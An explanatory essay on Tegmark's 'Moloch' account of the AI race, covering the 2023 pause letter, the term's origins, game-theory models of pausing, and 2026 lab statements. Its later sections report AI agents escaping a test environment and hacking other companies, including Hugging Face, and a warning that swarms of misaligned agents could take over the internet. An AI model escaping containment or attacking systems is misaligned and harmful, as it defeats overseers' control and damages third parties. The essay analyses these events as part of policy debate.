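# Max Tegmark's claim that "Moloch" drives the AI race

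## What Tegmark said in 2023 and where Moloch came from

In discussions of artificial intelligence, "Moloch" is a name for competition that drives everyone to an outcome none of them wants. The name comes from the Hebrew Bible, where Moloch is usually taken to be a god whose worshippers sacrificed their children to him. In April 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark used it to explain why AI companies kept building more powerful systems while their leaders spoke of grave risks. Tegmark argued that the leaders would like to slow down, but that a company that slows down alone loses to the companies that don't.

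Tegmark teaches at MIT, wrote *Life 3.0*, a popular book on the future of AI, and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the institute published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They described the labs as locked in an "out-of-control race" to build digital minds that not even their creators could understand or reliably control. They wanted the pause to cover all key actors and to be verifiable by outsiders, and they wanted the labs to use the time to develop shared safety rules with independent experts. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. AI research in general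 could continue.

Tegmark used the word "Moloch" in episode 371 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which Fridman released on 13 April 2023 as "The Case for Halting AI Development". The word does not appear in the letter. The interview lasts well over two and a half hours and includes a chapter of about twenty-five minutes on the letter.

### The argument on the podcast

Tegmark described the heads of the top companies as idealists who believe in AI's potential and are stuck in a horrible race, according to Video Highlight's *Max Tegmark*, a machine-made digest of the episode. In a machine transcript of one clip, *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake*, he names Sundar Pichai of Google and Sam Altman of OpenAI as examples. He said Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both acknowledged great risks and wanted to slow down once things got scary, though whether they really want this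 is open to dispute. He blamed commercial pressure, saying Moloch "is forcing them to go a little faster than they're comfortable with".

A chief executive who orders a unilateral pause, stopping while rivals continue, faces two kinds of pressure. The company loses market share, and its shareholders can replace the executive with someone who will start training again. Tegmark's argument needs the second pressure because a sufficiently frightened leader could decide to accept the loss of market share. If shareholders can replace that leader, accepting the loss isn't enough to sustain the pause. The argument therefore depends on whether shareholders at the particular company have that power.

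Tegmark concluded from this that the pressure had to come from outside and reach every company at once. He wanted all the leading developers, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, to pause together. According to Video Highlight's account, public pressure on the whole sector would help executives who already wanted to slow down but could not justify it to their shareholders if they acted alone. The pause letter could therefore work without changing Altman's or Pichai's mind, by giving them and their rivals the same excuse to slow down at the same time. In the longer run, Tegmark hoped for regulation, so that each company would know its competitors were following the same rules.

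Tegmark thought the same thing had already happened with social media. The companies had built algorithms that held people's attention by making them angry, and according to Tegmark they did so to sell advertising, without any malice. Competition then kept them from changing the algorithms. He said in *Connecting AI to the internet is a big mistake* that "nobody could have a less creepy algorithm" because the revenue would have gone to a rival. People blame other people for the hatred that followed, he said, "but it's really Moloch". He rejected the idea that some people are born with an evil gene and thought that situations bring out the best or the worst in people.

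Tegmark applied the name "Moloch" to war as well as markets. According to Summify's *Max Tegmark*, another machine-generated summary, he compared the AI race to the danger of nuclear war, where escalating incentives can lead rational governments to mutual destruction. Asked, in effect, why anyone would keep building something that might kill them, he answered that "Moloch is tricking us into doing it" and added that the trick works even on people who see through it.

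An obvious objection to a pause is that if American labs stop and Chinese labs don't, the pause only changes who wins the race. Tegmark had several replies, some stronger than others.

Tegmark settled on a six-month pause because nobody could seriously maintain that China would overtake the American labs in so short a time. This was quite a good debating move, since it answered the objection in advance, but it works only for a pause of about six months. If the safety work had still been unfinished in the seventh month, anyone who wanted to extend the pause would have had to answer the China objection without that argument.

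He also argued that the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear AI it cannot control. According to Video Highlight, his example of Chinese caution was a scientist the authorities had jailed for cloning humans. Tegmark presumably meant He Jiankui, who edited the genes of human embryos but did not clone anyone. The case supports his argument a little, since it shows that Beijing will punish a researcher for going too far in a prestigious field, but it does not show that Beijing would hold back a whole industry it regards as strategic.

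Tegmark's last and most ambitious reply was that building unsafe AI quickly "isn't an arms race, it's a suicide race", as worded in Madhav's *The Case for Halting AI Development*, a listener's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a suicide race, unlike an arms race, everyone loses, because whoever finishes first loses control of what they have built. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller, commenting on the summary, found the line a compelling answer to people who say that America must push ahead to avoid falling behind China.

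Tegmark's claim is conditional. He was "very confident" that companies would lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches humans across most intellectual work) if they built it very soon and as a black box that nobody understands. In the same clip he said he was quite confident that people could build powerful AI safely, given more time. Someone who thinks researchers already understand these systems well enough, or will by the time it matters, can accept his account of competition and still deny that the race is suicidal.

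Tegmark combined two separate ideas, Moloch and the suicide race. He used Moloch to explain why people who see the danger race anyway, an explanation that works only if they would lose something by stopping. By calling it a suicide race, he was trying to persuade them that they would gain nothing even if they finished.

### Ginsberg, Alexander and Boeree

The modern use of the name begins with Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", published in 1956. In its second part, Ginsberg asks what has destroyed the best minds of his generation and answers with a long chant against Moloch, "whose mind is pure machinery" and "whose blood is running money". The poem contains no game theory, and its Moloch is more or less all of industrial America, including its banks, factories, prisons, armies and apartment blocks.

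The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander added the game theory in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He took the poem as an answer to a question he found in C. S. Lewis, about why there are prisons and smokestacks when the earth could be fair and its people happy and wise. He also quoted a scene from a parody scripture in which a man complains to a goddess about widespread injustice that everybody hates. She tells him that in that case they should stop, which is a joke because none of them can stop alone.

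Alexander calls the underlying pattern a multipolar trap. People competing for some X get a chance to gain more of it by sacrificing something else they value. Those who take the chance pull ahead, and the others either copy them or fail. In the end, everyone has the same relative position as before but has lost what they sacrificed.

In his example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so if they all pollute, nobody makes any money. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If everyone runs one, everyone earns $700. Then one owner, Steve, switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own pollution, so he earns $999 while the rest earn $699. His neighbours see this and do the same, though none of the farmers is wicked or mistaken about his own interests.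 By the time 400 farms have switched off their filters, Steve earns $600, which is less than he earned when everybody filtered. Yet switching his filter back on would still cost him $300 and gain him only $1.

Alexander collected examples of very different kinds, among them arms races, population growth up to the limit of the food supply, cancer, and governments cutting taxes to attract business. He then had to explain why the world is not worse than it is, and he gave four reasons:

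- Resources are sometimes so plentiful that people can afford to spend them on things that don't help them compete.
- Physical limits put a floor under exploitation. An employer who never lets workers eat or sleep soon has no workers.
- Competitors are often competing to please somebody, such as customers or voters, and so what wins overlaps with what people want.
- People coordinate, through governments, laws and customs that punish the Steves.

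Alexander did not expect these to last. Technology removes the physical limits (machines need no sleep) and gives competitors new things to sacrifice. He had more hope for coordination but thought it was fragile too. He considered a strong central authority that would end competition within its own territory, but concluded that such a society would probably lose to foreign rivals without that restraint. This was a more general form of the China objection, made nine years earlier. His solution was a "Gardener", an entity devoted to human values and powerful enough to rule over all the competitors. He had a benevolent superintelligence in mind for the role.

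*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are 100 per cent selfish, and that niceness would already win in many cases if they were only 95 per cent selfish. The objection is also relevant to AI, because much of Tegmark's argument rests on the good intentions of the people running the labs. If they are as idealistic as he said, it is unclear why the remaining 5 per cent isn't enough for niceness to win.

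Tegmark knew the essay. Fridman's show notes for episode 371 link to it, and according to TubeGraph, a site that turns videos into topic pages, the episode presents Moloch as a "game theory monster" from a poem that Alexander analysed. But the two men drew nearly opposite practical lessons. Alexander hoped that superintelligence would end multipolar traps, while Tegmark warned that such a trap was about to produce superintelligence in the worst possible way, in a hurry and with nobody in control of it. Tegmark trusted the ordinary coordination that Alexander thought too weak, and he listed some of its successes. In *Moloch*, a blog post written after hearing the episode, Daniel Miessler (2023) notes that Tegmark's "anti-molochs" included gossip, the legal system and regulation. Gossip counts because it warns people about cheats, who then find fewer people to exploit.

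The disagreement is partly about timing. Tegmark also thinks that AI that reliably shares human goals could help solve humanity's other problems, but he wants the safety work done first. Alexander offers little guidance in his essay on how to make rivals wait for that work.

Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who makes videos about game theory, probably also shaped the version that Fridman's listeners heard. She had been on the Lex Fridman Podcast the year before, in episode 314, where the chapter on Moloch runs for almost half an hour. According to Summify's digest of that conversation, she described Moloch as a multipolar trap in which each person's short-term incentives lead to a bad result for all, and gave Instagram beauty filters as an example. An influencer who uses a filter gets more attention, so the others feel they must use one too. In the end everyone looks equally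 retouched and many feel worse about their own faces.

Boeree then discussed Moloch on the podcast of Tegmark's own organisation, the Future of Life Institute. *Liv Boeree on Moloch, Beauty Filters, Game Theory, Institutions, and AI* (2023) came out on 16 March 2023, four weeks before episode 371. When Tegmark explained Moloch to Fridman, he used overfishing as an example, and also influencers and beauty filters. He is unlikely to have come up with the second example independently. It is less clear whether he credited Boeree. Summify's list of people mentioned in the Fridman episode includes Alexander but not Boeree, though a machine-made list could easily miss a name said in passing.

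Her TED talk on the subject is better known, but it came too late to be his source. According to the summary in *TED talk on Moloch and AI*, she praises Anthropic's scaling policy, which the company published in September 2023.

### Carrigan's objection about capitalism

In May 2023 the sociologist Mark Carrigan objected to Tegmark's vocabulary in a short blog post, *Why do people who worry about the existential risks of AGI refuse...*, complaining that Tegmark "simply refuses to talk about capitalism". In Carrigan's view, Tegmark was trying to explain competition between capitalist firms but used folklore instead of political economy or even mainstream economics. Carrigan also suspected that Tegmark saw Moloch as a real force at work in society, which he found "incredibly weird" in someone so committed to reason.

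Carrigan quotes a definition of Moloch as a race towards a goal that offers an enormous payoff and guarantees destruction. That definition is Miessler's, not Tegmark's. Miessler offered it on 16 April 2023 as his own attempt, having found remarkably few elsewhere.

Tegmark did discuss capitalism in the full interview, contrary to the charge that he was silent about it. He used the phrase "the capitalist Moloch" and explained in some detail what he thought was wrong with an economy that optimises only for profit. He had studied economics in Stockholm before physics, and he praised capitalism for getting things done more efficiently, but he worried about what happens when the optimising goes on too long. Someone walking on a slightly wrong bearing gets closer to their destination for most of the way, then passes it and gets further away. A colleague had proved a mathematical result of this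 kind about systems that pursue one fixed goal indefinitely. Tegmark thought capitalism had followed the same path, bringing large gains at first, then environmental destruction and companies strong enough to capture their regulators. Video Highlight reports that he called this exactly analogous to the way a superintelligence might wipe people out. Carrigan partly concedes the point when he writes that Tegmark at times uses Moloch as a synonym for capitalist competition.

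The verdict on mysticism is more mixed. Alexander said explicitly that nobody literally believes in the demon. He thought picturing the system as a person helps readers notice that no person is running it. Tegmark mostly uses "Moloch" in this way. Replacing the word with "competition for advertising revenue" would not change the meaning of his passage on social media. His line about Moloch "tricking us" is harder to translate, because competition for revenue doesn't trick anybody. Like Carrigan, Miessler heard a demon in it, and came away thinking that Moloch might be the force that entices people into the game rather than the game itself.

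What is left of the criticism is narrower than Carrigan's title, and I think it is fair to call it serious all the same.

 

Tegmark explains why companies keep racing but says much less about why they entered the race. Altman and Hassabis chose to enter the field when they co-founded the labs they run, and they chose which investors to take money from. Blaming "Moloch" makes it easy to overlook those choices and see the leaders only as captives. It also makes it easy to leave ownership unchallenged. Tegmark proposed guard rails for companies that would otherwise keep competing for profit. A political economist could reasonably ask why those guard rails should hold, given what Tegmark had just told Fridman about regulatory capture.

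Replacing "Moloch" with "capitalism" would not fix the argument, however. Alexander considered that reading of Ginsberg's poem and decided that capitalism was a big piece of Moloch but "doesn't quite fit" (the slide deck *Metaphysical Demons in Organizational Theory* reproduces the passage). Nuclear-armed states are not firms, and the Soviet Union raced as hard as the United States did. Some people who talk about Moloch also use the word "capitalism". Civilization Emerging's *Misalignment, AI & Moloch*, a conversation between Boeree and the writer Daniel Schmachtenberger, has a chapter called "Capitalism & Moloch".

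The breadth of the term "Moloch" is a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, because someone who correctly blames Moloch for the AI race still doesn't know whether to work on company ownership or a treaty. Changing who owns the AI companies might weaken shareholders' influence but would do nothing about rivalry between the United States and China. A treaty might reduce that rivalry but do nothing about shareholders' influence.

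## What game theory says about stopping alone

Whether a company can pause alone depends on what it gets by stopping, what it gets by racing, and how much its rivals' choices change those payoffs. Game theorists put the payoffs in a table. The table below uses invented numbers for two labs that each decide whether to stop or race.

| | Lab B stops | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stops** | 6 each | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
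| **Lab A races** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | 5 each |

If either lab races, there is also a chance p of a catastrophe that leaves both with 0, so every payoff outside the top-left cell must be multiplied by 1 − p.

Suppose p is zero. A lab whose rival stops gets 10 by racing and 6 by stopping. A lab whose rival races gets 5 by racing and 2 by stopping. Each lab therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 each, when they would have got 6 each if both had stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

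Racing against a lab that has stopped is worth 10(1 − p), which falls below 6 once p passes 0.4. Above that point, a lab that is sure its rival will stop prefers to stop too. If it expects its rival to race, it still prefers to race, because 5(1 − p) is more than 2(1 − p) for any p below 1. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game (or stag hunt), in which each player holds back if confident that the other will.

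Tegmark's claims that labs are trapped and that they are in a suicide race therefore conflict. Labs are trapped in the strict sense only if p is below 0.4, which makes racing a fairly good bet. In a suicide race p is close to 1, and then no lab wants to race against one that has stopped. If all the labs believed they were in a suicide race, a little trust and a way of checking on each other would be enough to end it. At a p of 0.5, a lab should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 60 per cent likely to stop, but at 0.9, about 6 per cent is enough.

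The figure of 0.4 applies only to this illustration. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a more general rule. The value of p at which the game changes depends on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be, both measured from the outcome in which nobody builds the AI. The game changes at 50 per cent if the two are equally large, and at 10 per cent if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect this threshold, which is surprising given how much of the argument about China is about losing.

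Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), researchers at the American policy institute RAND, found a similar switch in a game between two countries. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* compares the harm a rushed system would do to both countries with what one country gains by rushing, which is a better chance of the first prize instead of the second. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger. If the harm is larger, mutual caution becomes stable, although mutual haste remains stable too. The size of the second prize does matter in this game, because somebody always builds AGI and the cautious option is to go slower, not to stop.

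### Grace's doubts about the arms race

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, made much the same point before Tegmark went on the podcast. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that an arms race is a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that AI doesn't look much like one if it has a substantial chance of destroying the world. She described a "suicide race" in which anyone building AI destroys everything, so the fact that others are building it is no reason to join them. In a milder version with a 50 per cent chance of doom, each player wants to do whatever the other does.

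Beyond the payoffs, Grace argues that people can coordinate just by wanting the same thing, though they tend to imagine coordination as a treaty that everyone wants to break. The whole world coordinates on eating almost no sand, for example, because hardly anyone wants to eat it. If AI is dangerous enough, spreading good information could be most of what coordination requires. She also lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of caution or on ethical grounds, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear energy, and guesses that economic forces are weaker than most people suppose.

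The list is decent evidence that competition doesn't always win. The sand is less help, because everybody agrees about sand.

### One unworried rival

Suppose that lab A believes p is 0.5 and lab B believes it is 0.1. If A stops, B expects 9 from racing and 6 from stopping. If A races, B expects 4.5 from racing and 1.8 from stopping. So B races whatever A does. A can see this, and expects 2.5 from racing and only 1 from stopping. B's lower estimate of p is therefore enough to make A race too, even though A believes the race is as likely as not to end in catastrophe.

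Even B would gain from an agreement that neither lab could break, since it would get 6 from a joint stop and expects only 4.5 when both race. But A can't rely on B's promise to stop, because B would do even better by breaking it.

Lowering the payoff from racing would work. If lost customers, legal penalties or public disgrace reduce it by more than 3 for any lab that races, B's 9 drops below 6 and B stops. A, now sure that B will stop, stops as well. Tegmark gives this role to public pressure, which in the illustration can work without changing anybody's mind about the danger.

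Too little pressure can backfire, however, by stopping the careful lab, A, while the careless one, B, races on alone. This happens when pressure lowers the payoff from racing by between 1.5 and 3, because A's payoff of 2.5 then falls below the 1 it gets by stopping. Grace reports that Alexander raised a similar worry in a post written after his Moloch essay: criticism from people concerned about safety would mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful companies. Tegmark's plan therefore needs pressure that is strong as well as general.

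Labs may also be unsure how worried their rivals are. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model two firms that each fear the other may be a "crazy type" that never stops. The technology is dangerous enough that two sensible firms would each stop if the other did. They found that when trust is low, the firms always race until disaster arrives. When trust is moderate, they may stop at once or race for ever, depending on what each expects. When trust is high, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race for ever. Faster news of a rival's stopping can help, but it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

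### When stopping alone pays

In the illustration so far, a lab facing a racer always loses by stopping, because the danger is the same whether one lab races or two. The factor 1 − p therefore multiplies the payoffs of both options and doesn't change which is better.

David Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar cancellation in a much more complex model. Because the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe hits both sides equally, the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision about when to deploy. Tan calls the result a "suicide region", where rational players deploy even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Raising the stakes makes the region larger. He doubts that smaller disasters would frighten anyone into stopping, since the prize for winning would remain.

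Tan assumes that the race is under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given. Abraham and colleagues, as he points out, model a choice made before the race starts. So the main question is whether one lab's decision to stop can still change what the other does. If it can't, Tan's remedies are to make unsafe deployment expensive for whoever deploys, or to share the prize. In the illustration, if a lone racer had to split the total of 12 equally with the lab that stopped, each would get 6, and stopping would be the better choice at any p above zero.

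The cancellation also fails if a second racer adds to the danger. Suppose the worried lab puts the risk at 0.5 with one racer and at more than 0.8 with two. Stopping alone is still worth 1 to it, but joining the race is now worth less than 5 × 0.2 = 1, so the lab does better by stopping and letting its rival have the prize.

That condition is hard to meet. If each lab's system carried an independent 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total risk with both racing would be only 75 per cent, and the worried lab would race. Each system's independent risk would have to exceed 60 per cent before pausing alone became the better choice. A comment under *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that if the losing lab's system is dangerous too, stopping can become the best choice whatever the rival does.

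Grace found another way a lab can benefit from caution against a determined racer. In one of her spreadsheet models, half of a lab's safety work also makes its rival's system safer. She set the chance of doom from an unaligned system at only 7 per cent and had the rival spend nothing on safety. The first lab did best by going as slowly as possible, even though this meant giving up its entire 50 per cent chance of winning, because making the likely winner half safe was worth more than the chance of beating it. Grace says that her models probably aren't very good, and this result depends on the rival using the research.

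A newer model lets firms slow down instead of stopping for good. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm at full speed. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of the safety research, a disaster could end both firms' profits.

When that risk is low, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown. In a middle range, they may either race or keep pace with the safety research, and both outcomes are stable. When the risk is high, it is no longer stable for both firms to race constantly, because the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. A lone slowdown works here because the danger depends only on the leader's technology, so the leader can make the world safer by itself until the rival catches up.

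Fudenberg and Koh work through a numerical example from the middle range. A leader that slows down alone, lets its rival catch up and then resumes racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout. Racing throughout is therefore better, but only by about 1.5 per cent. Although these numbers are invented, like those in the table above, they show that a leader that "cannot pause alone" may lose very little by pausing.

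A player's position in the race also matters. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states instead of two firms, includes the players' relative advantage as an explicit variable, on the grounds that a frontrunner may pause from a position of strength while a laggard is tempted to cut corners. In these models, the leader has the most room to slow down, whereas Tegmark spoke of the top companies as if they were all equally stuck.

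### How many racers, and what they know

The best-known early model of an AI race, from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), doesn't include the option of stopping. Each team has some level of ability and chooses only its level of precautions, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, ability minus precautions, finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to its level of precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also have a degree of "enmity", which ranges from not caring who wins to regarding a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

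The race becomes more dangerous with more enmity between teams and, usually, with more teams. Surprisingly, it can also become more dangerous when teams know more about each other's abilities and their own. In one example, two teams are at full enmity, and their abilities are spread over a range twice as wide as the range of precautions. If neither team knows anyone's ability, including its own, the formulas give no risk of disaster, because both take full precautions. The risk is about 33 per cent if each team knows only its own ability. It rises to about 42 per cent if both teams know everything, because a leader who can see a rival close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. With five teams, the risk is 60 per cent if no team knows any ability and about 67 per cent in the other two cases.

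Adding teams generally increases the risk, but it can reduce the risk when teams know only their own ability and ability counts for much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* move once and cannot respond to each other, so they can use information only to decide how recklessly to race. Its result about knowledge therefore does not show that verification would fail to turn a race into a joint pause. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can respond, and secrecy makes a joint slowdown harder to sustain because a firm that speeds up on unreleased models builds a lead before its rival notices. In part of the middle range, the slowdown survives only if that delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies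 to shorten it. Armstrong and colleagues also concede that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

### Ricón's objection about selfishness

The illustration allows a rough test of the 95 per cent claim in José Luis Ricón's reply to Alexander on Nintil. If each lab has a 5 per cent concern for the other lab's payoff, the point at which the prisoner's dilemma ends moves from 0.4 to about 0.38, which does little to help the labs escape it.

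The threshold drops much further, to 0.1, if a lab's leader counts the harm to the rest of humanity and so scores catastrophe at −30 instead of 0. Even a little altruism could do this, because there are so many people to care about. But it still doesn't make the leader stop alone. If the rival will race anyway and the danger is the same either way, humanity's expected loss is the same whether the leader stops or races, so it doesn't affect the choice, just as in Tan's model. This is a reasonable explanation of how idealists can end up racing. Their idealism gives them a reason to want a joint pause, but it gives them a reason to pause alone only if doing so makes the world safer.

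Ricón also argues that true prisoner's dilemmas are rare because people mostly meet again, and in repeated games smart players learn to cooperate. Sometimes they merge. His example is PayPal, where many people worked 100-hour weeks to defeat Elon Musk's X.com until the two companies agreed a 50-50 merger in March 2000. He admits that the story may be idealised. Armstrong and colleagues think that encouraging teams to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

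Repeated play does less to encourage cooperation when the race has an end. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, but the arrival of AGI ends the game, and after that no one can punish a lab that cheated. Cooperation is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful work brings high returns in the meantime. A lab that expects to build AGI next year has much less reason to protect its reputation for cooperating.

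### Payoffs and beliefs

None of these models can supply the real payoffs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which rejects the view that racing is in a country's own interest, says that only the order of the numbers in its tables should be given much weight. But in the illustration, the order of the payoffs changes with p.

It is also unclear whose payoffs belong in the table. A company that considers only its profits treats extinction as no worse than any other permanent end to the business, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to slow down if they took account of wider losses. A chief executive, however, could have a personal reason not to slow down. According to another comment on the LessWrong post, getting superintelligence quickly might determine whether an individual dies of old age or lives more or less for ever.

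The labs' beliefs are no easier to infer from their actions. Lab A, with a p of 0.5, and lab B, with a p of 0.1, are both racing, and both can truthfully say they would prefer everyone to stop. But only A would keep a promise to stop if nobody were checking.

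## What AI leaders and signatories say they want

Tegmark relied largely on what AI leaders had told him as evidence that they wanted to slow down. In September 2023, six months after the pause letter, he told The Guardian (2023) that many corporate leaders he had talked to privately wanted a pause but were stuck in a "race to the bottom" with each other. He did not name them. He also said he had never expected the letter to stop companies working towards models more powerful than GPT-4.

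Tegmark's account of what the leaders told him is second-hand, and he was campaigning for the policy they supposedly favoured. Executives may be frank with him in private because they have no audience to impress, but they may also agree out of politeness, since agreeing commits them to nothing. Nobody outside those conversations can tell how strongly the leaders felt, or whether they wanted a six-month halt or just somewhat less intense competition.

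### The early signatories

A few months before that interview, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), asked people who had signed the pause letter why they did it. For *Why They're Worried*, they sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. The respondents shared a belief that AI development was going too fast, and they wanted developers, regulators and the public to notice.

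Several signatories blamed competition without demonising the developers. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had spent a year as a visiting scientist at OpenAI, attributed the speed of AI development to market forces and the pursuit of money and power. Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan said the companies had no interest in destroying the world, but he thought a pause was unlikely, partly because they did not trust one another to take part. His emphasis on trust suggests an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

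Peter Reiner of the University of British Columbia said that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", which is how Tegmark expected public pressure to work. Reiner believed that the companies had slowed down a little, though he admitted that nobody could know. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, called building AGI a once-in-a-lifetime chance and doubted that people who realised this would let a group of researchers or ethicists stop them. If he is right, the leaders race because they want to win, and a promise from their rivals to stop would only improve their chances.

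Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course, and it was not peer reviewed. They acknowledge that their sample was tiny and biased. Everyone in the sample had signed the letter, and the students had deliberately emailed signatories from MIT. Only Tegmark mentioned Moloch. Struckman and Kupiec, who open the paper with a passage from "Howl", applied the word to what the others had said about competition. Their paper is decent evidence that some signatories had reached Tegmark's explanation without using the word, but very weak evidence of what the heads of the labs wanted, because it mostly records other people's guesses.

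### "Pacing the Frontier"

In 2026, people inside the labs said similar things on the record. Anthropic argued in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause the most advanced AI work, Quartz (2026) reported. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked other companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Altman then said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

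On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures at launch. The blogger Mowshowitz reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories made almost exactly Tegmark's claim, without mentioning Moloch, when they wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

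Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster commenting on the letter from outside, said, "I don't think anyone wants to stop AI now". But he read the letter as something like a call for help from people under competitive pressure to release products faster than they could control them.

The signers' comments support Tegmark's claim, with some exceptions. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the public list that a GitHub user saved on the day, shows that 533 of the signers worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta, and that 70 signers left a comment. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore of OpenAI did not want the United States to slow down while its competitors advanced. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, was much closer to wanting an immediate slowdown. He was afraid of every path he could see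 that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

Many of the commenters thought nobody would move first. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, was more hopeful. He thought coordination would become possible once people at the labs in China and America could see that the others also wanted to slow down. If he is right, the letter could do some good just by reassuring the labs about one another.

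How reassuring the letter is depends on what a signature means. Mowshowitz, who strongly supports the letter, points out that people could sign it while thinking any intervention now would be premature, and without endorsing a particular view of the risks. This helped it attract many signatories. It also means that a lab whose staff fear a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe can endorse the same words as a lab whose staff fear a 5 per cent chance, although in the two-lab game only the first would keep a promise to stop. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the phrase "emerging risks" was vague enough to mean either that summer's security failures or the end of humanity.

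The signers were a small minority of their companies' employees. Mowshowitz quotes an estimate by Andrew Trask, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by that evening, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Not signing doesn't show opposition, and the organisers seem to have focused on senior people. The signers included Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

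So did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. But The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that on the same day Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked the rival labs for talk "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values". Tegmark had named Meta among the companies that ought to pause together, but at least in public, Zuckerberg was not a reluctant competitor asking for help to slow down. His position is evidence against Tegmark's picture of the leaders as all trapped in the race. It doesn't refute the Moloch explanation, because one unworried rival is enough to keep the worried ones racing.

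### The calls of September and November

Pachocki (2026) went further than the letter in *An Alien Mind*, writing on 6 September that no lab had solved alignment (getting AI systems to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until there were shared safety standards.

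In the same essay he explained that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier". He stressed that he was not calling faster research "the right collective action", especially in the short term. He was describing a multipolar trap, since he thinks OpenAI has to do something that AI companies together perhaps shouldn't.

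The same day, OpenAI published figures on the use of AI agents in its research. Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Altman reposted Pachocki's essay as important. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it admitted it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely. This doesn't show whether OpenAI is being hypocritical, because a company that hates the race but can't leave it would behave the same way as one that enjoys the race and likes to appear thoughtful.

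Amodei published his own call for a slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

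1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance can be verified.

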